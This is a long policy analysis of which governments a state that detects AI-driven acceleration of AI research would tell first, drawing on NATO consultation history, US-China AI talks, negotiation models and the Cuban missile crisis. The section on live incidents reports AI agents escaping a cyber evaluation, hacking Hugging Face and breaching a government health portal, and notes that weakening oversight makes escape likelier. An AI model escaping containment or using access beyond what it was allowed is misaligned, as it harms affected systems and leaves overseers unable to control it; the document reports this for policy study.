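# Whom to tell first about AI acceleration: close allies, a wider coalition or rival states

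## What the decision is and who would face it

AI acceleration is a marked speed-up in AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research and development (R&D). A government has a Warning when it judges, from domestic evidence, that such a speed-up has begun or is close. It must then decide which other governments to tell, in what order, and whether to consult them or only inform them.

The US government is the most likely to face this decision. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, as ranking the two countries "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". Bessent is not a neutral judge, but Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, gives a similar picture in a report by the US government broadcaster VOA. He says that the United States is ahead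 and that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If a Chinese laboratory reached AI acceleration first, Beijing would face the same decision, with different allies.

### How AI research could speed itself up

In September, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) described the mechanism of AI acceleration. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. "Intelligence explosion" is an older and more dramatic term for an extreme case of AI acceleration, in which AI compresses years of advances into months or less. The paper concentrates on software, meaning better algorithms, data, code and training methods. A laboratory can use an improved model in its own research almost at once, whereas better chips usually have to wait for factories.

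As AI systems get better and faster at research tasks, a company in effect gains researchers, who build better systems, which add still more researchers. One estimate of how large this workforce could be starts from the roughly 10 trillion tokens (the small chunks of text that a model produces) that OpenAI alone can generate in a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher one working day, so OpenAI's capacity is equivalent to 20 million researchers. The estimate allows for a tenfold error in either direction and assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems do.

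Four things can slow the loop. Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some tasks may resist automation, and one such task can hold up all the rest. Some steps also take a long time, such as a large training run, which can last three months or more.

The paper quantifies only the first of these. In its model, the quality of AI software, $A$, grows as $dA/dt = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$, where $E$ is the amount of effective research labour, $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour helps, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Under full automation the researchers are software, so $E$ rises in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate of $A$ becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. If the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and if it is below 1, progress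 slows.

Chan and colleagues borrow historical estimates of $\lambda$ and $\beta$, which average 1.40 and 1.01 across three fields of AI research. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and the first nine take about 17 months in total, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as today. This calculation gives the paper's headline estimate of a tenfold speed-up within about 1.5 years. At that speed, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

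On the same numbers, the first three doublings take over ten months, after which progress is a little more than twice as fast as at the start. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks. A government that waited for unmistakable proof before telling other governments could therefore use up most of its time.

But the estimate starts from full automation of AI research, which no company has reached, and a Warning might come well before or well after that point. The calculation leaves out limits on computing power and data, and it keeps $r$ constant. In two of the three fields, the 90% range for $r$ extends below 1, where there would be no acceleration. The historical data also come from years in which computing power was growing fast, so some of the apparent improvement in software may be due to more chips, which Chan and colleagues say would bias $r$ upwards. They also list influences in the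 other direction, such as gains from improving a model after its main training, which most estimates ignore. The estimate is best read as an illustration of what happens if $r$ is about 1.4 and nothing else slows progress.

The authors judge that productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the threshold for a self-driven acceleration, though newer systems are probably getting close. They cite Anthropic's own figures: in March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's R&D work by itself, with people supervising only in broad terms, and by August it did 26%. Companies hold most evidence of this kind. Mandatory reporting rules either do not properly cover AI that a company uses internally or do not specify which indicators it must report, and the authors admit that nobody has precisely defined when an explosion has begun. A real Warning would therefore probably be an argument based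 on incomplete company data, and some of the officials hearing it would dispute it.

The paper recommends several ways for states to lower the risk of conflict. They should consider sharing information about incidents and agreeing norms for reporting early-warning indicators. They should also negotiate agreements against destabilising uses of AI, fund research on how to verify them, and make clear whether and how they would act, possibly with partners, to deter another country from scaling up automated research. The paper also recommends war games, which the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, has begun to run. It warns that a rival might threaten or take pre-emptive action if it expected another state to turn a modest lead into a decisive one. The paper does not specify whom a state should tell first, and its proposals could apply to either allies or adversaries.

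### Consultation, notification and the four orders

Consultation means telling another government before deciding, so that its view can change the decision. Notification means telling it what has happened or been decided, without asking for its view. Diplomats have good reason to blur the two, because a government that was only notified likes to say at home that it was consulted.

A government could share news of AI acceleration with three groups of other governments. Close allies are the handful of treaty or intelligence partners it trusts most. The wider coalition is the larger group of friendly states, which for the United States is roughly all NATO members plus its treaty allies in Asia. The rival is a state with competing AI programmes and hostile or distrustful relations with the government, which for the United States is China. The notice interval is the time between telling the first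 ally and telling the rival.

Suppose, then, that a US agency receives the Warning on a Monday morning. A company's internal measurements show that AI systems now do nearly all of its research and that its models are improving at twice last year's pace. Nothing has gone wrong abroad. The president means to decide on Friday whether to restrict the company's next training run. Washington could proceed in four ways:

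1. It calls a few close allies first. London and Canberra hear on Monday night and have until Thursday to give their views. Beijing hears on Friday, with the decision already made, so the notice interval is four days.
2. It briefs the wider coalition before the rival. Some thirty-odd governments need a briefing, many of them need time to form a view, and the Friday decision probably slips. Beijing hears the following week, unless it has learned of the matter from a leak.
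3. It gives simultaneous notice. On Wednesday at noon the same message goes to allies and to Beijing, and the notice interval is zero. This is notification for everybody, unless the message asks for replies and the president waits for them.
4. It approaches the rival directly. An American official speaks to Beijing on Tuesday, and the allies hear afterwards.

The order in which governments are told does not determine whether they have a say in the decision. London could be told first and still have no say if the president has already made up his mind. Washington could also tell Beijing last but give it a real chance to object by postponing the decision. Much of the disagreement about whom to tell first is partly about who should have a say, so it helps to separate the two questions.

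### The channels that exist in December 2026

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Washington and Beijing agreed to launch new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May. On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc reports that Bessent presented this as a line of communication, well short of a treaty, and that the American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the discussion. Beijing gave no immediate answer.

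It had agreed by the end of that week, when Xi Jinping finished a state visit to Washington. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November.

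It is doubtful how much of this works yet. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

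News searches up to 4 December found no report that the November round took place. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* had reported that both sides confirmed it for 27 November, and three days before that date a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as set for that month. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays the South China Morning Post, says the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism is unclear and that Bessent and He did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Officials may have met quietly, or the round may have been postponed.

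Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its readout, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement.

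The two militaries have their own hotline, which Beijing suspended in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed to restore it in November 2023, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* describes contacts since then as limited. Defence officials from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication, and the governments have said they will finish a memorandum on the subject. One suspension is weak evidence about how an AI channel would fare, but it shows that a political dispute can close a line meant for emergencies, and a Warning could easily come during such a dispute.

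Allies share older and more general forums. A NATO member that considers its security threatened can call for consultation under Article 4 of the alliance's treaty. The G7 brings together the large industrial democracies, and the Five Eyes partnership links the intelligence services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The US-EU dialogue on China has also just met in Brussels, for the first time since September 2024. Shorouk News' *عقد الاجتماع الثامن للحوار الأمريكي الأوروبي حول الصين في بروكسل* relays the State Department's account of the meeting, which lists strategic assessments of China, economic security and foreign policy, but no item on AI. A US official with a Warning would therefore have plenty of ways to reach allies, though these forums were not designed for such a message.

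### A slow acceleration and a live incident

The US-China channel is for incidents, and the Monday scenario doesn't include one. The experts VOA interviewed about likely triggers all described something more tangible. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

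There are already real cases. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber evaluation and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In such incidents, the facts largely determine whom to tell first. The country whose systems are under attack needs to know at once, whether it is a close ally or a rival, and it may discover the attack before anyone tells it.

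A slow acceleration has no victim who should obviously be told first, so the government that holds the Warning is free to choose the order. Unlike an incident report, which admits a fault, a Warning may reveal an advantage, and Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead with China. Bessent said in November that this lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An administration that thinks so could faithfully use the incident channel to report runaway agents and never mention a research speed-up on it. It is also unclear whether the channel would cover a speed-up. In December Gong Ke, a Chinese specialist in AI strategy, was still urging the two sides to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents they must report,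 according to Free Press Journal.

The two situations can also overlap. Chan and colleagues expect human oversight to weaken as AI takes over more of the research, which makes an escape more likely in the same laboratories where progress is speeding up. If the company's AI agents turned up in a Chinese network on the Wednesday of the scenario, Washington would have to call Beijing that day, whichever of the four orders it had begun to follow.

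None of the official statements, news reports or research named so far sets out an order in which a government would notify others of AI acceleration. That is weak evidence about what governments have planned, because such a plan could well be classified. Without an official text to draw on, the four orders come from how allies have consulted one another in the past and from proposals written for related problems. Few authors have defended any of them for this exact case.

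## What alliances promise about consultation

The United States has promised in several treaties to consult its allies when security is threatened. Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 covers the most countries and has the longest public record. Under it, members "will consult together whenever, in the opinion of any of them", a threat exists to the "territorial integrity, political independence or security of any of the Parties". The treaty does not define "security", and Article 4 sets no deadline for a meeting and requires no response beyond consultation.

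### How a request works

Any of NATO's 32 members can request consultation if it believes there is a threat, even if it is not the country threatened. It does not have to persuade the others that the threat is real. Eight members made a joint request on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, even though Ukraine is not a NATO member, according to The Conversation's *Ukraine invasion*.

The request goes to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political decision-making body, which the secretary general chairs. Every member keeps a permanent delegation in Brussels, so the Council can meet at short notice. Ambassadors usually attend, though Adevărul's *NATO convoacă o reuniune de urgență la Bruxelles* notes that ministers or heads of government can attend instead. The country that asked for the meeting presents its case, and the others respond.

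The Council may then agree on joint action, issue a statement, or do neither, so a request guarantees little more than a place on the agenda. The Council decides by consensus, which means a single government can block a joint decision but not the discussion. CP24's *Explaining NATO's Article 4 after Estonia sought consultations over Russian airspace violation* (2025) contrasts Article 4 with Article 5, under which allies pledge to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Bob Deen, an analyst at the Clingendael think tank in The Hague, told CP24 that Article 4 lets any ally urgently put a threat on the Council's agenda.

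NATO also uses the word "consultation" loosely. In NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4*, it covers exchanging information, discussing a problem to seek consensus, and telling allies about decisions a government has already taken. The last of these is only notification, but the alliance accepts it as consultation. Turkey called a meeting in July 2015 partly to inform its allies of measures it was already taking after terrorist attacks. A US president who made a decision and had the US ambassador tell the Council a few hours later could therefore claim to have consulted NATO.

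### The nine requests so far

NATO counts nine requests for consultation under Article 4 between 1949 and September 2025, all made since 2003. The Russian newspaper Kommersant still listed nine in *Как применялась 4-я статья устава НАТО*, published around the time of an incident in Poland in November 2026.

| Date | Who asked | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2003 | Turkey | Danger to its people and territory from war in neighbouring Iraq |
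| 22 June 2012 | Turkey | Syrian air defences shot down a Turkish jet |
| 3 October 2012 | Turkey | Syrian shells killed five Turkish civilians |
| 3 March 2014 | Poland | Rising tension in Ukraine after Russia's aggressive actions |
| 26 July 2015 | Turkey | Terrorist attacks in Turkey |
| 28 February 2020 | Turkey | Air strikes killed Turkish soldiers in Idlib, Syria |
| 24 February 2022 | Bulgaria, Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Slovakia | Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine |
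| 10 September 2025 | Poland | Russian drones entered Polish airspace |
| 23 September 2025 (date of the meeting) | Estonia | Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace on 19 September |

The results of consultations have varied. In 2003 NATO agreed on defensive measures for Turkey and ran an operation there from late February to early May. After Turkey lost a jet in June 2012, Ankara soon said it would settle the matter by diplomacy alone, according to Kommersant. After the shelling in October 2012, NATO agreed to deploy Patriot air-defence missiles, but in response to a separate request that Turkey made seven weeks after the consultations.

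The two requests of September 2025 came within two weeks of each other. Poland asked first, after Russian drones crossed its border during an overnight attack on Ukraine. Volodymyr Zelensky said the attack involved about 415 drones and more than 40 missiles, according to To Vima's *What NATO's Article 4 Means as Poland Calls for Talks*. Kommersant reports that 19 drones entered Poland, and Polish and allied forces shot some of them down. Two days later NATO launched Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen air defence on its eastern flank, and several allies sent extra fighter aircraft, according to Mediafax's *Ce măsuri a luat NATO*.

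Estonia then asked for a meeting after three Russian jets flew into its airspace on 19 September. Russia denied the violation. The Council met four days after the flight, and NATO warned Moscow that it would answer further breaches with "all means", as Fox News' *Concerns grow over Russian incursions into NATO airspace* reports. Three anonymous European officials told the broadcaster that Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, had clashed with Estonia's prime minister and argued that repeated requests would weaken Article 4. NATO and the Estonian government both described Rutte as supportive. The worry attributed to him came up again in November 2026, when Kommersant's *Rapporteur* relayed another anonymous report, that his office had advised members to hold back from using the article.

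After three Russian cruise missiles fell in south-eastern Poland on 20 November (initially reported as two missiles and a drone), Warsaw asked for a Council meeting without invoking the article. Poland's deputy defence minister called the meeting part of regular consultations among allies, according to Fakti.bg's *NATO discusses Russia's violation of Polish airspace*. Another Kommersant article, *Без статьи, но с советом*, explains that the two kinds of meeting have essentially the same format, but a formal request carries far more political weight.

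The ordinary meeting still led to an allied statement blaming Russia and to NATO's top commander moving a surveillance aircraft forward, as Enikos' *Στο πλευρό της Πολωνίας το NATO* (2026) reports. But Rutte said on 1 December that there was "no consensus" on Polish calls to shoot down approaching missiles over Ukraine, according to ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026). Allies would have disagreed about this even if there had been a formal request.

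Defence24's *Russian missiles in Poland. Allies cautious over NATO Article 4*, citing Reuters, gives another reason for restraint. Some European members do not know how far the United States would support them, and they would rather not ask than get a weak answer in public.

The Polish case is useful for a government with news about AI. Washington could ask for an ordinary NATO meeting to share a Warning, without invoking Article 4 and formally stating that an ally's security is under threat. Beijing might still read a sudden meeting as a sign of trouble.

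### The stronger promise of 1956

NATO's Article 4 leaves a government free to decide first and consult later. Canada tried to change that practice in April 1954 with a resolution urging members to tell the Council about political developments that concerned other allies. John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, supported the resolution but said that a country with worldwide interests could not consult in every case, and that in a sudden emergency it was "more important to take action than to discuss the emergency". According to NATO's own account, governments could still voice this reservation today.

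In May 1956 the Council asked three foreign ministers, Lester Pearson of Canada, Gaetano Martino of Italy and Halvard Lange of Norway, to advise it on non-military cooperation and greater unity, according to the NATO text of their report. While they worked, Britain and France secretly planned with Israel to attack Egypt and retake the Suez Canal, and they attacked without telling Washington. The crisis badly divided the alliance's leading members just as the ministers were finishing their report. NATO describes Suez as the catalyst that made it practise political consultation in earnest.

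The Committee of Three, as the ministers became known, set a much higher standard than Article 4. It said consultation meant collective discussion "in the early stages of policy formation, and before national positions become fixed", not just telling the Council about decisions already taken. The committee said members should inform the Council of any development that significantly affected the alliance, and should not adopt firm policies or make major political pronouncements on such matters without adequate advance consultation. It allowed an exception where circumstances made this "obviously and demonstrably impossible".

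Under this standard, a government that has the information must tell its allies, even if nobody has asked. This applies to any matter significant to the alliance, whether or not a member feels threatened. AI acceleration would easily qualify. But the Council approved these rules as recommendations, so a member that ignores them does not break a treaty.

The exception also depends on who interprets it. In December 1956 Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons about the Council's decision. Hansard's *Council Meeting* records his view that emergencies might make consultation "obviously impossible", and that national governments were ultimately responsible for protecting national interests. Yet Suez had not been such an emergency. Britain and France had three months to consult their allies between Egypt's nationalisation of the canal in July and the attack at the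 end of October. They kept quiet because they expected Washington to object.

A president with a Warning could be tempted in the same way, but he could not easily claim that he lacked time. In the Monday-to-Friday scenario, he has about as long as NATO took to meet after the Russian jets entered Estonian airspace. If AI acceleration unfolds over months, as in the estimate by Chan and colleagues, he would have more time. Secrecy would be a better excuse than urgency, but the Committee of Three made no exception for secrecy.

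Consultation can also fail because the allies have nothing to say. *Non-Military Cooperation* reprints a later review of how the 1956 rules had worked. When the United States and Britain told their partners that they meant to intervene in Lebanon and Jordan, several expressed no opinion. The reviewer noted that the Committee of Three had not dealt with such silence, which was especially common on questions outside the treaty area. Allies could well be silent about AI research too, since few foreign ministries could judge a company's internal measurements within days, and Washington might then take their silence for agreement.

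### The Athens Guidelines

Nuclear weapons forced NATO to be more exact about when there would be time to consult. Dirk Stikker, then its secretary general, told American officials that he wanted guarantees about US nuclear weapons and guidelines for their use. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, prompt agreement would leave more time for the harder questions and give the Athens meeting something specific to discuss. In April 1962 Stikker sent the Council a special report on defence policy. Ministers met in Athens from 4 to 6 May, and NATO's communiqué (1962) lists procedures on the role of nuclear weapons, the "Athens guidelines", among the subjects. A history published by NATO describes the guidelines as the alliance's first steps towards a common nuclear policy.

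The fullest account of their content here comes from a historical summary of unclear origin on an Italian blog, *Su la testa Europe nuclear weapons USA* (2013), so its exact wording deserves some caution. The guidelines tied consultation to the type of attack:

- If the Soviet Union launched an "unmistakable" nuclear attack on Western Europe, there would be no time to consult.
- If it attacked with conventional forces, or with nuclear weapons on a smaller scale, consultation would be possible.
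- The United States and Britain also declared that they intended to consult the Council before using nuclear weapons "anywhere in the world", but only "if time permits".

Stikker also suggested that a smaller group of allies exercise political control over the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, but few members were interested. So the alliance had already faced the choice between a few partners and all of them.

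The weakness of the Athens guidelines is that the government with the weapons decides whether there is time to consult. Five months after the Athens meeting, John F. Kennedy told allies about his blockade of Cuba only after he had decided on it.

A rule of this sort could work for AI. Governments could agree in advance that a slow acceleration calls for consultation, while an attack by runaway AI agents allows only notification. They could also set a number of days for each case, which the Athens formula did not. In 1962, though, allies knew that the weapons existed, and many of them would have been on the battlefield. Today, allies may not know that a company's research has sped up, and they would have to take Washington's word for how urgent the situation was.

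### Consulting allies around talks with a rival

In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe and to offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. The United States would negotiate alone, but the missiles would be based in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. The allies therefore wanted a say in the talks, and NATO created the Special Consultative Group to give them one.

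An American official chaired the group, and the other members sent officials from their capitals. It met around the time of the negotiating rounds in Geneva. The American side reported what the Soviet negotiators had said and what it was considering offering, and allied officials could object before Washington settled its next position. The Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the first missiles arrived, and returned in 1985. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

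This comes close to the Committee of Three's idea of consultation, because allies could comment before the policy was decided. They also had some power over the outcome, since the plan needed their territory. But the group could not bind a president. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Ronald Reagan discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles with Mikhail Gorbachev without first consulting US allies. Margaret Thatcher flew to the United States the following month to object.

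A similar group could meet before and after each round of the US-China talks on AI. London and Tokyo would hear regularly what Washington had told Beijing, so it would matter less who received any single message first. The group would have to exist before a Warning arrived. NATO had almost two years between its decision on the missiles and the start of formal negotiations in November 1981, but the president in the Monday scenario has four days.

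### The treaties with Pacific allies

Several of the partners Washington might call first are not in NATO. Their treaties with the United States have their own consultation clauses, and small differences in wording matter.

ANZUS, the 1951 treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States, repeats NATO's Article 4 almost word for word but requires the threat to be "in the Pacific". Australia could argue that a Chinese reaction to AI acceleration would be felt there, but it would have more trouble arguing this about a purely digital danger. New Zealand's position is weaker because the United States suspended its security obligations to it in 1986 in a dispute over visits by nuclear ships.

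The US-Japan treaty of 1960 provides for consultation at either side's request whenever the security of Japan or "international peace and security in the Far East" is threatened. Neither condition requires an armed attack, so Tokyo could plausibly ask for talks if it feared that a Warning would destabilise relations between Washington and Beijing. In notes exchanged with the treaty, the United States also promised to consult Japan before making major changes to its deployments there or their equipment, and before using Japanese bases for most combat operations elsewhere. This promise is firmer than Article 4 because it names particular decisions and requires consultation beforehand. No equivalent promise covers computing power or AI models.

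South Korea's 1953 treaty with the United States has the narrowest clause: the two governments consult when either believes the political independence or security of one of them is threatened "by external armed attack". Faster AI research at an American company is not an armed attack, so Seoul could invoke the clause only if it thought the news might lead to one, perhaps because North Korea or China would use force before the American lead grew.

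### Would a Warning fall under Article 4?

On the wording alone, an ally could probably invoke Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty over AI acceleration. The article has no geographical limit, and a threat to a member's "security" need not be an armed attack. *A Neglected Younger Sibling*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, notes that the article has already been extended to terrorism and organised crime. An ally could say that it feared runaway AI agents in its hospitals and power grid, or a war if a rival tried to stop the American advance. Nobody could rule the request out of order, because the article requires only that the ally itself believe there is a threat.

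Past practice is a weaker guide. CEPA found that the first seven requests for consultation each concerned either Russia in Eastern Europe or Turkey's fears about the Middle East, and the two requests since then were also about Russia. None was about the conduct of an ally or a private company. Here the alleged danwould come from a business in the country that most members rely on for defence. Members that already hesitate to test American support over Russian missiles would have even more reason to hesitate over an American laboratory. If one did ask, the United States would have to attend the discussion but could block any decision.

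None of the nine requests concerned AI, and NATO's account of the article does not mention it. An ally or official may still have proposed using the article for AI, but for now the case for doing so has to rest on the article's text and on analogy.

The United States could also make the request itself, for example because it feared that a rival would steal the company's models. That would suit a plan to brief the wider coalition, but not a plan to call a few close allies first. Article 4 has no procedure for telling only some members, so all 32 delegations would be present, while Australia and Japan, as non-members, would be left out. Washington would have to use bilateral or intelligence channels to reach London and Canberra on Monday night.

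The greatest difficulty is that an ally can ask only about something it knows. Turkey could count its dead and Poland could track the drones on radar, but no foreign government can see a company's internal measurements. It is also unclear whether Article 4 would oblige Washington to reveal them. If American officials concluded that the speed-up threatened a member's security, the text would require consultation. But an administration that regards its lead as a protection, as Bessent does, could hold a Warning without ever concluding that any member was in danger. The Committee of Three's rule that members should report whatever significantly affects the alliance would cover that case, but no ally could enforce it. After a leak, any member could get the Council to discuss the matter within days, but until then the allies would depend on Washington's willingness to tell them.

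## The case for consulting a few close allies first

The US government will tell allies about a Warning early only if it sees some advantage in doing so. The argument that it would benefit rests on negotiation theory and precedent, especially the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

In the Monday scenario, the president has one company's internal measurements and a few days to decide whether to believe them. A close ally can check them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could go through the company's records and judge whether AI really does nearly all of the research or the company has overestimated AI's share. Its staff would have no stake in defending the American agency's initial assessment. If they found a mistake before Washington told Beijing, they would prevent a false alarm.

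Allies can also improve the message to the rival. A diplomat in Canberra who reads the draft may notice a sentence that Beijing would take as an ultimatum. Early notice also gives allies time to protect themselves, by searching government networks for runaway AI agents or by tightening security at their own laboratories before the news sets off attempts to steal models. When Washington does approach Beijing, allies can support its offer with commitments of their own. If the president offers to limit the next training run in return for Chinese restraint, Britain can promise that the work won't move to London.

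Each extra government makes the secret harder to keep and the briefings slower, so the argument is for two or three confidants at most.

### How one ally's assent can win over another

James Sebenius, a negotiation scholar at Harvard, examined the general question of whom to approach first in *Sequencing to Build Coalitions* (1996). Muenster and Reisinger (2026) note that his examples range from land purchases to political endorsements, and that in each a negotiator had to choose whether to approach the "harder" or the "easier" parties first. In Sebenius's method, the negotiator works backwards from the party that is hardest to win, asking whose agreement would most influence it, then who would influence that party, and so on until he reaches someone he can call today. If Japan would wait for Australia, and Australia for Britain, the negotiator would call Britain first.

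The economists Bernard Caillaud and Jean Tirole modeled a similar idea mathematically in *Consensus Building* (2007). A sponsor needs a group to approve a project. Each member gains $G$ if the project suits her and loses $L$ if it does not, and she initially believes it will suit her with probability $p$. If she had to decide without studying the sponsor's evidence, she would approve when her expected gain, $pG$, was at least as large as her expected loss, $(1-p)L$, which requires $p \geq L/(G+L)$. She can also find out for certain by studying the evidence, which takes effort equivalent to a loss of $c$. This is worthwhile only if $p$ lies between $c/G$ and $1-c/L$. She refuses without reading if $p$ is below that range and approves without reading if it is above.

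In Caillaud and Tirole's *Consensus building* (2007), a sponsor wants a group's approval with as little scrutiny as possible. He therefore looks for a member who will study the evidence and whose approval would persuade a doubtful colleague to approve without reading it. This "persuasion cascade" can win over even a member who would have refused to look at the evidence if the sponsor had approached her first. The keenest supporter is a poor first choice because she approves without reading the evidence, so the others learn nothing from her approval.

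Suppose that Canberra puts the chance that the Warning is correct at 50% and needs 60% before it will back Washington in public. In the model, this threshold means that backing a false alarm would hurt Canberra 1.5 times as much as backing a true one would help it. London studies the evidence first and judges correctly 80% of the time, whether the Warning is true or false. (The model itself assumes that whoever investigates never makes a mistake.) Out of 100 such Warnings, London endorses 40 of the 50 true ones and 10 of the 50 false ones. Since 40 of its 50 endorsements are correct, Canberra should raise its confidence to 80% when it hears one. That is above the 60% it needs, so it backs Washington without studying the evidence itself.

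A refusal would spread in the same way. Only 10 of the 50 warnings that London rejects are true, so Canberra's confidence in the warning would fall to 20%, and Washington would find Canberra harder to convince. Canberra's agreement would also only repeat London's judgement, so it should carry no extra weight with Tokyo, and a statement with ten signatures could rest on one check.

If Washington mainly wants to find out whether it is right, there is a case for asking London and Canberra separately, without telling either what the other said. If both were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, two endorsements would raise 50% confidence to 94%. *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure* (Hu and Sobel, 2018) compares consulting several advisers simultaneously with consulting them in sequence, and concludes that consulting in sequence "won't be better, but it need not be worse".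 The published version (Hu and Sobel, 2022) describes a manager who would never get permission for his favourite project by consulting in sequence. However, Hu and Sobel's advisers all know the same things and choose what to reveal, whereas allied intelligence services would know different things.

The sponsor also designs the cascade for his own benefit, and Caillaud and Tirole point out that the members generally want more communication than he offers. If Washington asks an ally to sign on the strength of London's word, the ally might reasonably ask to see the evidence.

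### Why the same endorsement would not persuade Beijing

Canberra learns from London's endorsement because it believes London might have refused. Beijing may not believe this. Suppose Beijing also starts out 50% confident that a Warning is true, but expects London, out of loyalty, to endorse 48 of every 50 true Warnings and 45 of every 50 false ones. Out of 100 Warnings, it would then expect London to endorse 93, of which 48 would be true, so an endorsement would raise its confidence only to about 52%. A refusal would change its confidence far more, lowering it to about 29%, but Beijing would expect only 7 refusals.

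Beijing would learn more from an endorsement by a government with a record of saying no to Washington. If Beijing thought such an ally would reject half of all false warnings and still endorse 48 of the 50 true ones, an endorsement would raise its confidence to 66%. This is a reason to include at least one independent-minded ally among the first few, although such an ally is also more likely to object.

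Washington wants Beijing to believe the warning, but it may also want Beijing to accept a proposal, and an ally's endorsement could make that harder. In the model, news that a project suits one member encourages another only if their interests tend to coincide. If their interests are unrelated, there is no cascade, and if they are opposed, one member's approval is bad news for the other. If London welcomed a limit on training, Beijing could see the limit as a way to lock in the American lead.

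Canberra might also suspect that London endorsed Washington's claim out of loyalty, and then the cascade would fail among the allies too. The difference is that Canberra can ask what British experts saw and whether they were free to disagree. For London's endorsement to be credible, Washington has to give London the underlying evidence before deciding, which in practice means consulting it.

### Who heard what on 22 October 1962

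John F. Kennedy learned on 16 October that the Soviet Union had installed missiles in Cuba. He chose to respond with a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and announced it on television at 7 p.m. on Monday 22 October, when it was midnight in London, Paris and Bonn. Diplomatic records make it possible to time most of the notifications:

| Who heard | From whom | Washington time | Hours before the speech |
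|---|---|---|---|
| David Ormsby Gore, British ambassador | Kennedy | Sunday, just before lunch | About 30 |
| Harold Macmillan, British prime minister | David Bruce, US ambassador | Monday, 7 a.m. | 12 |
| Charles de Gaulle, French president | Dean Acheson, former secretary of state | Noon | 7 |
| Konrad Adenauer, West German chancellor | Walter Dowling, US ambassador | 2.15 p.m. | Just under 5 |
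| North Atlantic Council | Acheson | 5 p.m. | 2 |
| John Diefenbaker, Canadian prime minister | Livingston Merchant, former US ambassador | 5 p.m. | 2 |
| Anatoly Dobrynin, Soviet ambassador | Dean Rusk, secretary of state | 6 p.m. | 1 |
| Most other ambassadors, in groups | State Department officials | After Dobrynin | Under 1 |

Britain heard about 30 hours before the Soviet Union, counting from when Ormsby Gore was told, or 11 hours before, counting from when Macmillan was told. Canada heard one hour before the Soviet Union. Merchant told Diefenbaker that Macmillan and other leaders were hearing "similarly and concurrently", but Bruce had seen Macmillan ten hours earlier.

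Ormsby Gore's conversation came closest to consultation. His *Washington telegram No. 2636 to Foreign Office* (1962) describes how Kennedy asked him to come to the White House unseen and told him that nobody else outside the US government knew. Kennedy asked whether he thought it better to launch an air strike followed by a blockade, or to impose a blockade alone. Ormsby Gore preferred the blockade alone. He argued that few people abroad would think the missiles justified an attack, and that Moscow might use an attack as cover for a move against Berlin. Kennedy replied that he and his colleagues had already reached the same conclusion, so it is hard to know whether a different answer would have mattered.

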